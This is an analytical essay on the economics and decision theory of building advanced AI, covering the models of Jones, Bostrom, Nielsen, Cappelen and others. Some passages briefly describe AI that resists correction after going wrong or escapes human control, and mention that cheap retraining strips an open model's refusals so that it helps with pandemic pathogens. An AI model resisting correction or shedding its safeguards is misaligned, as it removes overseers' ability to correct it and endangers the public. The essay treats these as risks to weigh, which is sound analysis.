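Whether near misses are too improbable to worry about depends on how bad they are. Suppose that AI has a 50% chance of being aligned, that aligned AI is worth 1 and no advanced AI is worth 0.3, and that ordinary failures are worth 0. Building then has an expected value of 0.5, which is 0.2 more than not building. If some of the failures are near misses worth −*N*, they cancel that advantage once their probability reaches 0.2/*N*.

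| How bad a near miss is, compared with how good aligned AI is | Probability that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 20% |
| 50 times as bad | 0.4% |
| 1,000 times as bad | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 million times as bad | 1 in 5 million |

Someone can safely ignore a one-in-a-thousand chance of the worst future if they think it is about as bad as the best future is good, but not if they think it is a thousand times as bad.

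Tomasik gives a similar calculation for people whose only aim is to reduce suffering. He supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that it could. Giving an AI a concern for suffering can then remove at most that millionth, whereas a sign flip would produce nearly all the suffering that is possible. If *s* is the default share and ε is the chance of a flip, the concern does more good than harm when

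(1 − ε)*s* > ε(1 − *s*),

which simplifies to ε < *s*. So the chance of a flip would have to be below one in a million. Tomasik calls this simplistic, and he does think that public concern for suffering is valuable because it produces people who study such problems. For anyone who mainly wants more happiness, near misses threaten much less, since there is far more room for happiness to rise than to fall.

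The same reasoning applies to alignment research. If near misses are 50 times as bad as success is good, a project that raises the chance of success by ten percentage points does net harm if it also raises the chance of a near miss by more than 0.2 points. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small for machines that don't exist, which makes it hard either to dismiss near misses or to justify abandoning alignment because of them. Precautions that take little effort, such as independent checks on an AI's goals, are easier to defend because they lower the risk of a near miss without lowering the chance of success.

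### Alignment without control, and control without alignment

An AI may also be fully aligned and still leave people powerless, or be misaligned but easy to correct. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. It treats alignment and control as separate problems, and so distinguishes four outcomes for a very powerful AI.

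| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| People are in control | AI promotes human flourishing (best) | AI sometimes acts against people, who can correct it (third) |
| People have lost control | AI improves human welfare, but nobody can direct it (second) | AI acts against people, who cannot stop it (worst) |

Druzin and colleagues describe the two middle outcomes as short of catastrophic and call the second only arguably better than the third. They regard alignment as a fail-safe in case control is lost, because an aligned AI that escaped control would still treat people well, even though it would take away much of humanity's agency.

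Near misses are a reason to prefer a controlled, misaligned AI to an uncontrolled one that seems aligned. People can correct slightly wrong values only if they still control the AI. Suppose the uncontrolled, aligned outcome is worth 0.8 and the controlled, misaligned one 0.5. If one in ten AIs that seem aligned is really a near miss worth −5, giving up control is worth 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.22, which is less than 0.5. But control is worth little if people don't notice that anything needs correcting, which was the problem at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

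The table also leaves out a world that never builds advanced AI. In all four cells, AI "grows extremely powerful", so their order can't show whether people should have built it. For someone who considers both middle outcomes worse than life without advanced AI, building it would turn out well only if people solved both problems.

Both aligned cells also depend on the people who set the AI's goals wanting what is good for humanity, which alignment doesn't guarantee. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* argues that even aligning AI with a society's ordinary values could lock in that society's moral failings.

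### Nielsen on power in many hands

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the debate about rogue AI distracts from a more basic danger, which is that superintelligence would give enormous destructive power to whoever used it. He builds on Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" that some technology may be cheap, easy to make and able to end civilisation. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin".

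Nielsen's main example is a doomsday cult that asks a superintelligence for a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. Such groups exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists, and one historian says police found enough sarin gas in its possession to kill over four million people. It killed far fewer, partly because it wasn't very competent, and Nielsen worries that AI would make such groups more competent.

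An aligned AI that followed its developer's rules would refuse to help someone seeking a pandemic virus. But the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training could make an openly available model much more helpful to such a person. Armies and intelligence agencies will also want AIs without the usual restrictions. Nielsen argues that unrestricted systems will always be easier to build, because understanding the world is a clear target for engineers, while people keep disagreeing about what an AI should refuse to reveal.

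Even if every AI is perfectly aligned with its user, the risk of disaster depends heavily on the number of users. If 1,000 people have access to an AI that could help them end civilisation, and each has a 0.01% chance of trying and succeeding in a given year, the yearly chance of disaster is about 9.5%. With 100,000 such people, disaster within a year is almost certain.

Nielsen's best evidence that alignment research makes this worse is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they like. Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s as a way to align AI. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and that success drew enormous sums of money into the race to build more powerful systems. Nielsen expects the pattern to continue, because companies have much more reason to pay for safety that helps sell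 products than for defences against pandemics or for better government.

The example shows that alignment work can speed things up, but not by how much. A company with a rude and unreliable chatbot had a strong commercial reason to fix it, and would probably have found a way to do so soon. Nielsen also accepts that alignment reduces some risks. He compares it to arm strength in an Olympic swimmer, who needs strong arms but will do worse overall by training only them. He would ask whether a given safety project makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens the rest of society.

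People have so far dealt with dangerous technologies as problems appeared, and Nielsen calls this the best reply to his argument. Someone in 5000 BCE who heard that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power would have predicted ruin. They would have been wrong, because laws and institutions also improved. Nielsen doubts that institutions can improve fast enough this time.

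If he is right, aligned AI is worth less than people hope, but that does not make unaligned AI any better. Unaligned AI would bring the same dangerous knowledge into the world, and nobody would be directing the AI.

### A climb to Armageddon

In *AI Safety* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne go further than Nielsen and argue that safety measures can be harmful because they work. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks a friend for some chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones, and a friend who understood this would refuse to give it to her.

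They apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

1. **Certain failure:** a safety failure will happen.
2. **Getting worse:** the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison:** we expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. **Common decency:** if we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

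It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though they think other definitions would work.

A safety measure that lowers the yearly chance of failure can increase the expected damage, because failure tends to come later, when the AI is more powerful. Suppose an AI's power is 1 in the first year and rises by 1 each year, and a failure does damage equal to the square of the AI's power at the time. A failure in year two does 4 units of damage and one in year ten does 100. If the yearly chance of failure is *h*, the first failure comes after 1/*h* years on average, and its expected damage is (2 − *h*)/*h*². With *h* at 50%, the average wait is two years and the expected damage is 6. If a safety measure cuts *h* to 10%, the average wait rises to ten years and the expected damage to 190, more than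 30 times as much.

The calculation counts only the harm. Cappelen and colleagues consider the reply that, before it fails, AI might do enough good to make up for that harm. In the example, the safety measure delays failure by an average of eight years, so each of those years would have to bring 23 units of benefit. Cappelen and colleagues find it too uncertain that the good effects would outweigh the bad.

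Cappelen and colleagues also consider the possibility that disaster is coming whatever anyone does. In one example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first successful attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues agree that you should save the village. They reply that with AI, nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen regardless, and that making AI seem safe could attract money and bring the final disaster sooner. The example still shows a weakness in judging safety measures by the size of the first failure, since what matters is the total harm from all the failures.

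Another response is to limit the damage instead of preventing the fall. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as an antiviral drug, but they worry about measures that also affect when failures happen, because damage rises steeply with power. In the example, a failure that is certain to happen at a power of 5 does 25 units of damage. If failure is equally likely at 1 or 9, the average power is the same, but the average damage is 41 units. They concede that some measures do both jobs well. Handles fixed to the cliff, for example, would help the climber go higher, and she could also grab them to slow her fall.

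### When the climber can reach the top

The conclusion depends mostly on the premise that failure is certain. If people who get through ten years without a failure have solved the problem for good, the expected damage changes a great deal.

| Yearly chance of failure | Expected damage if the danger never ends | Expected damage if it ends after ten years | Chance of reaching the end |
|---|---|---|---|
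| 50% | 6 | 5.9 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 190 | 19 | 35% |
| 1% | 19,900 | 3.6 | 90% |

Mediocre safety still increases the expected damage, from 5.9 to 19. But it also raises the chance of success by about 35 percentage points, so it is better than no safety if success is worth more than about 38 units. Very good safety is better than either, because it raises the chance of success and also reduces the damage. The original argument is therefore only partly right, since some safety can be worse than none if success is worth little.

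Cappelen and colleagues offer three reasons to doubt that safety will ever be good enough. First, it depends on fallible people, rules and machines. Second, safety gets disproportionately harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye may be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. Causing destruction doesn't require such precision. Third, even if AI strengthens safety as fast as it increases the danger, the balance between the two will fluctuate, and a brief lapse in safety is enough for a disaster.

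These are good reasons to expect failures, but a risk can last forever without causing one. If the yearly risk starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance that a failure never happens is about 81%. If the risk falls more slowly, to a half, a third and a quarter of its starting value over the next three years and so on, failure is certain eventually, but humanity still has about a 47% chance of getting through the first thousand years. The argument holds only if safety improves slowly and disaster comes soon enough to matter.

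Cappelen and Hawthorne discuss success more directly in a later paper with Simon Goldstein, *AI Survival Stories* (2025). It replies to a critic who defends the possibility that people survive because they align powerful AI. The paper raises several challenges to that story, including the likelihood that AIs will form goals that conflict with human ones. Such challenges can make success improbable, but the original climber argument needs it to be impossible. *AI Safety* does consider someone who accepts a very small chance of success for the sake of a utopia. It replies that the potential damage will probably outgrow the benefit, but this is a judgement about their relative size and does not follow from the four premises.

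People might also learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. That holds only if every climb is equally likely to end in a fall. Their definition of failure also leaves room for learning, because it excludes incidents that kill nobody, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Developers can learn from many such incidents before the first disaster, provided the incidents resemble it.

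A LessWrong commenter discussing *AI Safety*, by Cappelen and colleagues, objected that the leading proposal from people like Yudkowsky is to pause or halt AI development. In the paper's climbing analogy, that would stop the climb, whereas chalk helps it continue. *AI Safety* itself lists a ban on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies its argument might support.

Whether to build advanced AI is a separate question from whether to make it safer. Suppose not building it is worth 0, and the danger ends after ten years. With a 50% yearly chance of failure, building is worthwhile only if success is worth at least about 6,000 units. That threshold falls to 55 units at a 10% yearly chance and 4 at 1%. Mediocre safety leads to the largest expected disaster in this example, but it also makes building easier to justify than it would be with no safety. That could tempt people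 to build AI when they would otherwise have refused.

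## Jones's model of economic growth against extinction risk

Whether advanced AI is worth the gamble depends partly on how much success would improve people's lives. The economist Charles Jones measures this using economists' methods for valuing income and safety. His paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) compares ordinary economic growth with no risk from AI to much faster growth with some chance that AI kills everyone. The paper appeared in a journal in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

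Jones gives extinction a value of zero and ordinary life a positive value, so he assumes the asymmetry between them. He asks how much extinction risk faster growth could justify.

### Diminishing returns to wealth

Economists use "utility" to mean how good a person's life is at a given level of consumption (the goods and services they use). An extra $1,000 improves a poor person's life more than a rich person's, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. Almost all of Jones's results depend on how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises.

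The risk-aversion parameter, γ (gamma), determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility approaches a ceiling.

Jones's model also depends on how much people value wealth compared with staying alive. Economists put the value of a 40-year-old American's life at about $10 million, based on what people will give up to reduce their risk of death. If that person has 40 years left, each year is worth about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

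If *u*(*c*) is the utility of consuming *c*, and *u*′(*c*) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption, this value is

*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*)/(*u*′(*c*)*c*).

It rises as people get richer, because they have a better life to lose and less use for another dollar.

### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's simpler model, society chooses in advance how many years, *T*, to run a powerful AI. Consumption grows at a rate *g* for each of those years, but each also carries a risk δ of extinction. All the growth and risk then arrive at once, and the survivors keep their new level of consumption for ever.

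If consumption today is 1, expected utility is proportional to

e<sup>−δ*T*</sup>*u*(e<sup>*gT*</sup>).

The size of the population and the discount rate multiply this expression but don't affect the best *T*. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives

−δ + *g* × *u*′(*c*)*c*/*u*(*c*) = 0,

which rearranges to

*v*(*c*) = *g*/δ.

Another year of AI brings growth worth *g* years of consumption, but the extinction risk brings an expected loss of δ*v*(*c*) years of consumption. Society should switch the AI off when this gain and loss are equal.

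Jones takes *g* to be 10%, which he considers generous, since American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. With δ at 1%, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Under logarithmic utility, *v*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*, so ln *c* has to reach 4. Consumption is then about 55 times today's level, which takes 40 years to reach at 10% growth. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about 33%, which is the source of Barnett's one-in-three figure.

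| γ | Years to run the AI | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Accepting a 33% risk of extinction looks less compelling given the gain. Using AI for 40 years raises expected utility from 6, its level with no AI, to 6.70. Stopping after 20 years raises it to 6.55, more than three-quarters of that gain, with an 18% risk.

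The answer is also very sensitive to δ. If the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on, whichever γ in the table is right. Jones calls both values of δ "completely made up".

People with different incomes should also disagree about whether to run the AI. With γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, an average American would refuse to run it. For someone with half the average consumption, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of their own consumption, so by the same rule they would run it for more than five years, at a total risk of about 10%. The gamble is still unfair, since extinction would kill them both.

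### A single gamble

In Jones's richer model, if there is no AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year for ever, but there is a one-off chance at the start that everyone dies. The model gives later years less weight, at a rate of 2% a year that combines discounting and mortality.

If the value of the future is *U*<sub>0</sub> without AI and *U*<sub>AI</sub> with successful AI, the highest acceptable risk is

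1 − *U*<sub>0</sub>/*U*<sub>AI</sub>.

With γ at 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*. A constant utility of 7, discounted at 2% a year, is worth 7/0.02 = 350. The shortfall 1/*c* shrinks as people get richer, so its discounted total is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 without AI, when consumption grows 2% a year, and 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 with AI, when it grows 10%. The future is therefore worth 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, which makes the highest acceptable extinction risk 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%. In the earlier break-even formula, no advanced AI is worth about 0.95 times as much as aligned AI, so alignment has to be at least 95.1% likely to justify building it.

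The table gives Jones's limits, including those for an AI that makes consumption infinite at once.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones's (2025) slides summarising the work, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, give the limit as "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3, which is stricter than the working paper's 4.9% for γ of 2.

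Infinite wealth adds so little because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, people today have a utility of 6 and can never have more than 7, and ordinary growth will close much of that gap. With γ at 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, so any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds that implication unappealing, and much of the economic literature uses a γ above 1.

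However, the ceiling may rise. A thousand years ago, no amount of money could have bought antibiotics. If AI produces new kinds of goods, and not just more of the existing ones, a model with a fixed ceiling undervalues AI.

### Longer lives

Medical advances raise the acceptable extinction risk much more than economic growth does. If AI cuts yearly mortality from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years, and the highest acceptable risk for γ of 3 rises from 1.9% to 26.5%.

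Most of that comes from the extra years. At a combined rate of 2%, a good life of constant quality is worth 1/0.02, or 50, years of utility. At 1.5%, it is worth about 66.7 years. Someone who gained no income would therefore accept a risk of up to 1 − 50/66.7, or 25%, to get the longer life. The ceiling doesn't limit the benefit of extra years, since each one adds a full year of utility. Bostrom's 2026 model, which measures the benefit of AI directly in life expectancy, relies on the same effect.

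Jones describes mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units", because death is the same outcome whether cancer or AI causes it. He admits that many people would not equate a 10% chance of human extinction with the certain death of 10% of the population. Growiec and Prettner argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that the two differ because having children can partly or fully make up for individual deaths, but nothing can make up for extinction. Anyone who accepts this should set a lower limit on extinction risk than Jones does.

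### Why another model accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner reach a far stricter limit in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their main case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. A benevolent planner should then build AI only if the chance of immediate, fatal misalignment is below 0.28%. The first section quoted this figure as 0.0028%, which appears in one sentence of the paper, but the paper's table lists 0.0028 as a probability, which is 0.28%.

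Even 0.28% is a surprisingly low limit, since a γ of 1.5 lies between the values for which Jones would accept risks of 35% and 4.9%. The faster growth can't explain the low limit, because faster growth makes AI more attractive. The difference comes from the value each model assigns to a year of life.

Jones chooses his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence, the lowest consumption at which a person can survive, and measure consumption in multiples of it. Their limit of 0.28% implies that people now consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level and value a year of life at about 430 years of consumption. For an average American, a year of life would be worth about $17 million.

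| Assumptions, with γ at 1.5 | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Jones's growth and discount rates, a year of life worth 6 years of consumption | 10% |
| Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates, a year of life worth 6 | 16% |
| Their growth and discount rates, a year of life worth about 430 | 0.28% |

Jones's calibration seems much more believable. If an average American consumes 47,000 times the subsistence level, subsistence costs about a dollar a year. At 50 times the subsistence level, Growiec and Prettner's formula gives a limit of about 9%. Their broader conclusion that a γ above 1 calls for great caution still holds at 9%, but it no longer means that AI has to be almost perfectly safe.

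They also leave out any fall in mortality, which they acknowledge would make the gamble more attractive. In Jones's model with γ at 1.5, halving mortality raises the limit from 10% to about 34%. But they include a danger that Jones leaves out, an AI that starts out aligned but later goes wrong and resists correction. If such a failure would come after 50 years, their planner accepts up to a 1.2% chance of it.

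### What discounting leaves out

The 1.2% limit is higher than 0.28% only because of discounting. At 3% a year, a loss 50 years away counts for 22% as much as the same loss today. In the same model, the planner should build even an AI that is certain to kill everyone, as long as the deaths come at least 196 years later, because a loss that far away counts for at most 0.28% as much as one today.

Someone who values future people as much as present ones will reject this. In Jones's model, if AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls to zero as the combined rate of discounting and mortality approaches zero. This is because extinction would forfeit an endless future, in which ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the utility ceiling anyway. Bostrom's 2003 calculation supports the same caution without assuming an endless future.

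But caring more about the future raises the highest acceptable risk if AI also lengthens lives. Jones lowers the combined rate to 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% if AI halves mortality. A constant good life for everyone is then worth about 182 without AI and 2,000 with it, so the highest acceptable risk is about 91%. With the same rates but no fall in mortality, the limit is 3.1% when γ is 2.

Much of the 91% comes from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow permanently faster. He therefore offers a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long. The population doubles, and a planner who adds up everyone's utility without discounting accepts an extinction risk of up to 50%.

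The limit falls further if people discount their own later years. Tom Houlden's forum post (2024) describes a version of the model that separates this discounting from the planner's concern for future generations. If people discount their own lives by 1% a year, doubling life expectancy justifies an extinction risk of at most 25%, even if the planner cares equally about every generation. The same medical advance can therefore justify a 91%, 50% or 25% risk, depending on how the model counts the people who benefit.

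All three figures assume that a world without advanced AI never finds the same medicine. If ordinary research halved mortality 50 years later, the 91% would fall to about 22%, and Jones's 25%, which is for a longer life with no extra income, would fall to about 16%.

### Houlden's extensions

In Jones's simpler model, the economy stops growing when society switches the AI off, so all future growth comes from AI. Houlden assumes the economy grows by 2% a year without AI and spreads the risk over the years the AI runs. With γ at 1.01, *g* at 10% and δ at 1%, the optimal running time falls from 37 years to 15.

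For exactly logarithmic utility, Houlden's assumptions lead to a simple rule. If *g*<sub>0</sub> is growth without AI and ρ is the discount rate, society should stop when

*v*(*c*) = (*g* − *g*<sub>0</sub>)/δ − *g*<sub>0</sub>/ρ.

The first term counts only the extra growth from AI. The second is subtracted because extinction would also destroy the growth that people could have had without AI. At a 5% discount rate, the right-hand side is 8 − 0.4 = 7.6, which the value of a year of life reaches after 16 years. At 1%, it is 8 − 2 = 6, the value of a year of life today, so the AI is not worth switching on. Jones's best-known result, the one-in-three gamble, no longer holds if people would keep getting richer without AI and give enough weight to the future.

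Houlden also asks whether a six-month pause would help if it cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. AI raises growth to 30% in this example, so waiting means giving up a lot of growth. The pause helps only when utility has little curvature (γ close to 1) and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%. Its effect on the value of the future ranges from a gain of 3.27% to a loss of around 0.4%.

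Houlden originally found that waiting was better in only a few cases when society could choose the length of the pause and each year of it lowered the risk by 10% or 20%. One was a 13-year pause that cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.27%. Houlden wrote that a pause was worthwhile only if risk fell quickly and either returns to consumption diminished weakly or the discount rate was low.

In August 2025 Houlden added a correction. The code had returned the best answer near its starting point, not the best overall, and a full search found worthwhile pauses that it had missed. The correction applies to the choice of how long to pause, not to the results for growth without AI.

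A long pause can be better than running the AI immediately, even when returns to consumption diminish quickly. In one example, γ is 2, the discount rate is 1%, and growth is 2% without AI and 30% with it. The yearly extinction risk from running the AI starts at 1% and falls by about 10% for each year of waiting. Running the AI immediately, for the best length of time, raises the value of the future by 0.2% compared with never running it. Waiting 40 years first raises it by 1.2%. People lose little by waiting because their well-being is already fairly close to its upper limit, and by then the AI is safe enough to run for more than 11 years instead of one.

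Houlden acknowledges that merely waiting probably won't make AI safer and that someone also has to invest in safety research.

Jones estimates how much safety research would be worth to people who care only about themselves. Someone who values their life at $10 million should pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. How much society should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's central case, spending a year's GDP on safety would cut a 1% extinction risk to 0.75%.

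Jones then ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effect of spending and the value of life. The best level of spending averaged about 8% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in about a third of them, because the risk was already small or spending could do little to reduce it.

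## Bostrom's 2026 model for people alive today

Jones found that longer lives can justify far more risk than faster growth can. In February 2026 Bostrom released *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper whose argument relies almost entirely on the benefit of longer lives. He counts only people alive now and works out when they should want superintelligence, given that it might kill them all.

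Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI often make. In his analogy, a patient with severe heart disease may live for several more months without an operation. The operation could kill them, but if it works they gain many healthy years. They might do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, if they live long enough.

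Everyone now alive will die without a radical advance in medicine, most of them within a few decades. In Bostrom's 2003 argument, a long delay lost very little because later generations would still enjoy the benefits. The 2026 model excludes later generations, so a future without advanced AI is worth only the years that present people have left.

### Forty years or fourteen hundred

Bostrom puts those remaining years at 40 on average, the rounded difference between a global life expectancy of 73 and a median age of a little over 30. In the success case, he assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, about 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. If that rate never rose with age, people would live another 1,400 years on average, roughly (1/0.0007).

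Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%.

On the scale used for the break-even probability, a future without advanced AI is worth 40/1,400, or about 0.029, and extinction is worth 0. Extinction is therefore still worse than not building advanced AI in this model, but the gap is so small that a 3% chance of success is enough to justify building it.

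The general version uses four quantities:

- *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate without superintelligence.
- *m*<sub>1</sub> is the yearly death rate after a successful launch.
- *q*<sub>0</sub> is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence.
- *q*<sub>1</sub> is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

(These death rates have nothing to do with *m*, the value of an unaligned AI's future.) At a constant death rate, people live for 1 divided by that rate, so life without superintelligence is worth *q*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>0</sub> and life after a success is worth *q*<sub>1</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>. Launching is better when (1 − *x*)*q*<sub>1</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub> exceeds *q*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>0</sub>, which means

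*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub>*m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*q*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>0</sub>).

If superintelligence fails to cure ageing and only extends remaining life from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. Bostrom also gives limits for cases where life afterwards is better as well as longer.

| Quality of life after success | 1,400 years left | 60 years left |
|---|---|---|
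| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

In an interview released in November 2026, Bostrom called an estimate of 1,200 to 1,400 years "quite conservative", since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* points out that neither the interview nor the paper offers clinical evidence that such lifespans are possible. However, the simple model can justify accepting a high risk even if they are unlikely. If aligned superintelligence had only a 10% chance of delivering 1,400 years and otherwise delivered 60, success would give people 194 years on average, and they could still accept a risk of up to 79%.

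### Waiting for a better surgeon

The simple model offers only a choice between now and never. Bostrom next lets people wait while research makes AI safer. As in Binder's model, the risk of a failed launch after *t* years is *p* = *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. The average number of years people have left is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>(1 − *p*)/*m*<sub>1</sub>.

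The first part is the time people live before the launch. The rest is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the length of life afterwards. Setting the derivative to zero gives *p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) = *m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>, so people should launch when the risk has fallen to

*p* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

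This is almost the same as Binder's rule, *h*/(*r* + *h*), with the ordinary death rate in place of the risk to the whole species. But the death rate is 2.5% a year, 25 times the 0.1% background risk in the earlier illustration, where a transition risk that started at 20% and shrank by 5% a year justified a wait of 46 years. By Bostrom's rule, people should launch once the risk is below about 32%, so with a starting risk of 20% they shouldn't wait at all.

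A longer wait makes sense if AI starts out more dangerous. Suppose launching now has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and this risk falls by 10% a year. An immediate launch gives people now alive an average of 700 more years. Waiting 9.4 years is optimal and raises this average to about 910. By then, about 21% of the people now alive have died of other causes, and the launch still has a 19% chance of killing the rest.

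The next table gives the best waiting times in Bostrom's model for a starting risk of 50%. Each column after the first adds an assumption to the column before it.

| Yearly fall in risk | Basic model | Future years discounted at 3% | Life twice as good after success | Extra years gradually worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | never launch | launch now | launch now |
| 0.1% | launch now | 142 years | launch now | 1.9 years |
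| 1% | launch now | 29 years | launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

In the basic model, both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, people die of other causes faster than AI becomes safer. If it cuts the risk by 90% a year, the work is nearly finished after two years. Waits are longest at rates between these, and with a starting risk of 50% they never exceed ten years.

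To estimate how fast the risk would fall, Gan compares the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed with a 40% chance if developers must first make a convincing case that each system is safe. Gan treats the stricter regime as equivalent to a one-year pause. If safety kept improving at that pace, the best wait in Bostrom's basic model would be nearly five years, and the risk at launch would be below 4%. But the percentages are forecasters' judgements, and later years of research would probably achieve less than the first.

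### Discounting and better lives

The basic model values a year of life in the thirtieth century as much as next year. At a 3% discount rate, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or about 18 present years, and one of 1,400 years is worth about 33. The longer life expectancy is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, so the highest acceptable risk, if the choice is between building advanced AI now and never building it, falls from 97% to 44%.

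Discounting therefore favours patience here, whereas in Binder's model it favoured haste. It is also easier to defend here than in most long-term calculations, because Ord objected to discounting benefits to other people, and Bostrom is describing how people weigh up their own lives. For people alive today, a 142-year wait is effectively the same as never launching, because hardly any of them would live to see the launch.

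If life after success is twice as good, the limit rises again, to 72%. Even an infinitely good future would not justify launching regardless of the risk. With the risk at 50% and falling by 10% a year, people should still wait about 3.6 years, because they care almost entirely about their chance of living to see that future, and a short wait improves that chance. A large enough gain in quality also reverses the effect of discounting, because impatient people want the better life to begin soon.

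Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom models this reluctance by making the value of a life proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted years raised to the power 0.74. Doubling those years then multiplies their value by only 1.67, so a coin flip between double and nothing isn't worth taking. This adjustment lowers the now-or-never limit from 72% to 61%.

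The exponent comes from health economists' studies of how people value extra years. It seems to describe choices between 10 and 20 years reasonably well, but nobody has experience choosing between 40 years and 1,400. If extra centuries soon stopped adding much value, the acceptable risk would be lower, just as it was when Jones capped the benefits of wealth.

### The old, the sick and the poor

People have 40 years left on average, but older and younger people would want different launch dates. In the basic model, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a person with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years, while a person with 10 years left should want to launch after about four months. The risk would still be 48% then, and the younger person would be exposed to it too.

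Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom says their people still have fewer years left on average because their lives are shorter. Many moral views give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, which would make the best launch date earlier for everyone.

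Giving extra weight to the badly off could also favor a later launch. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. A launch could then deprive the young of important decades for the sake of extra centuries that matter little, so people should wait significantly longer.

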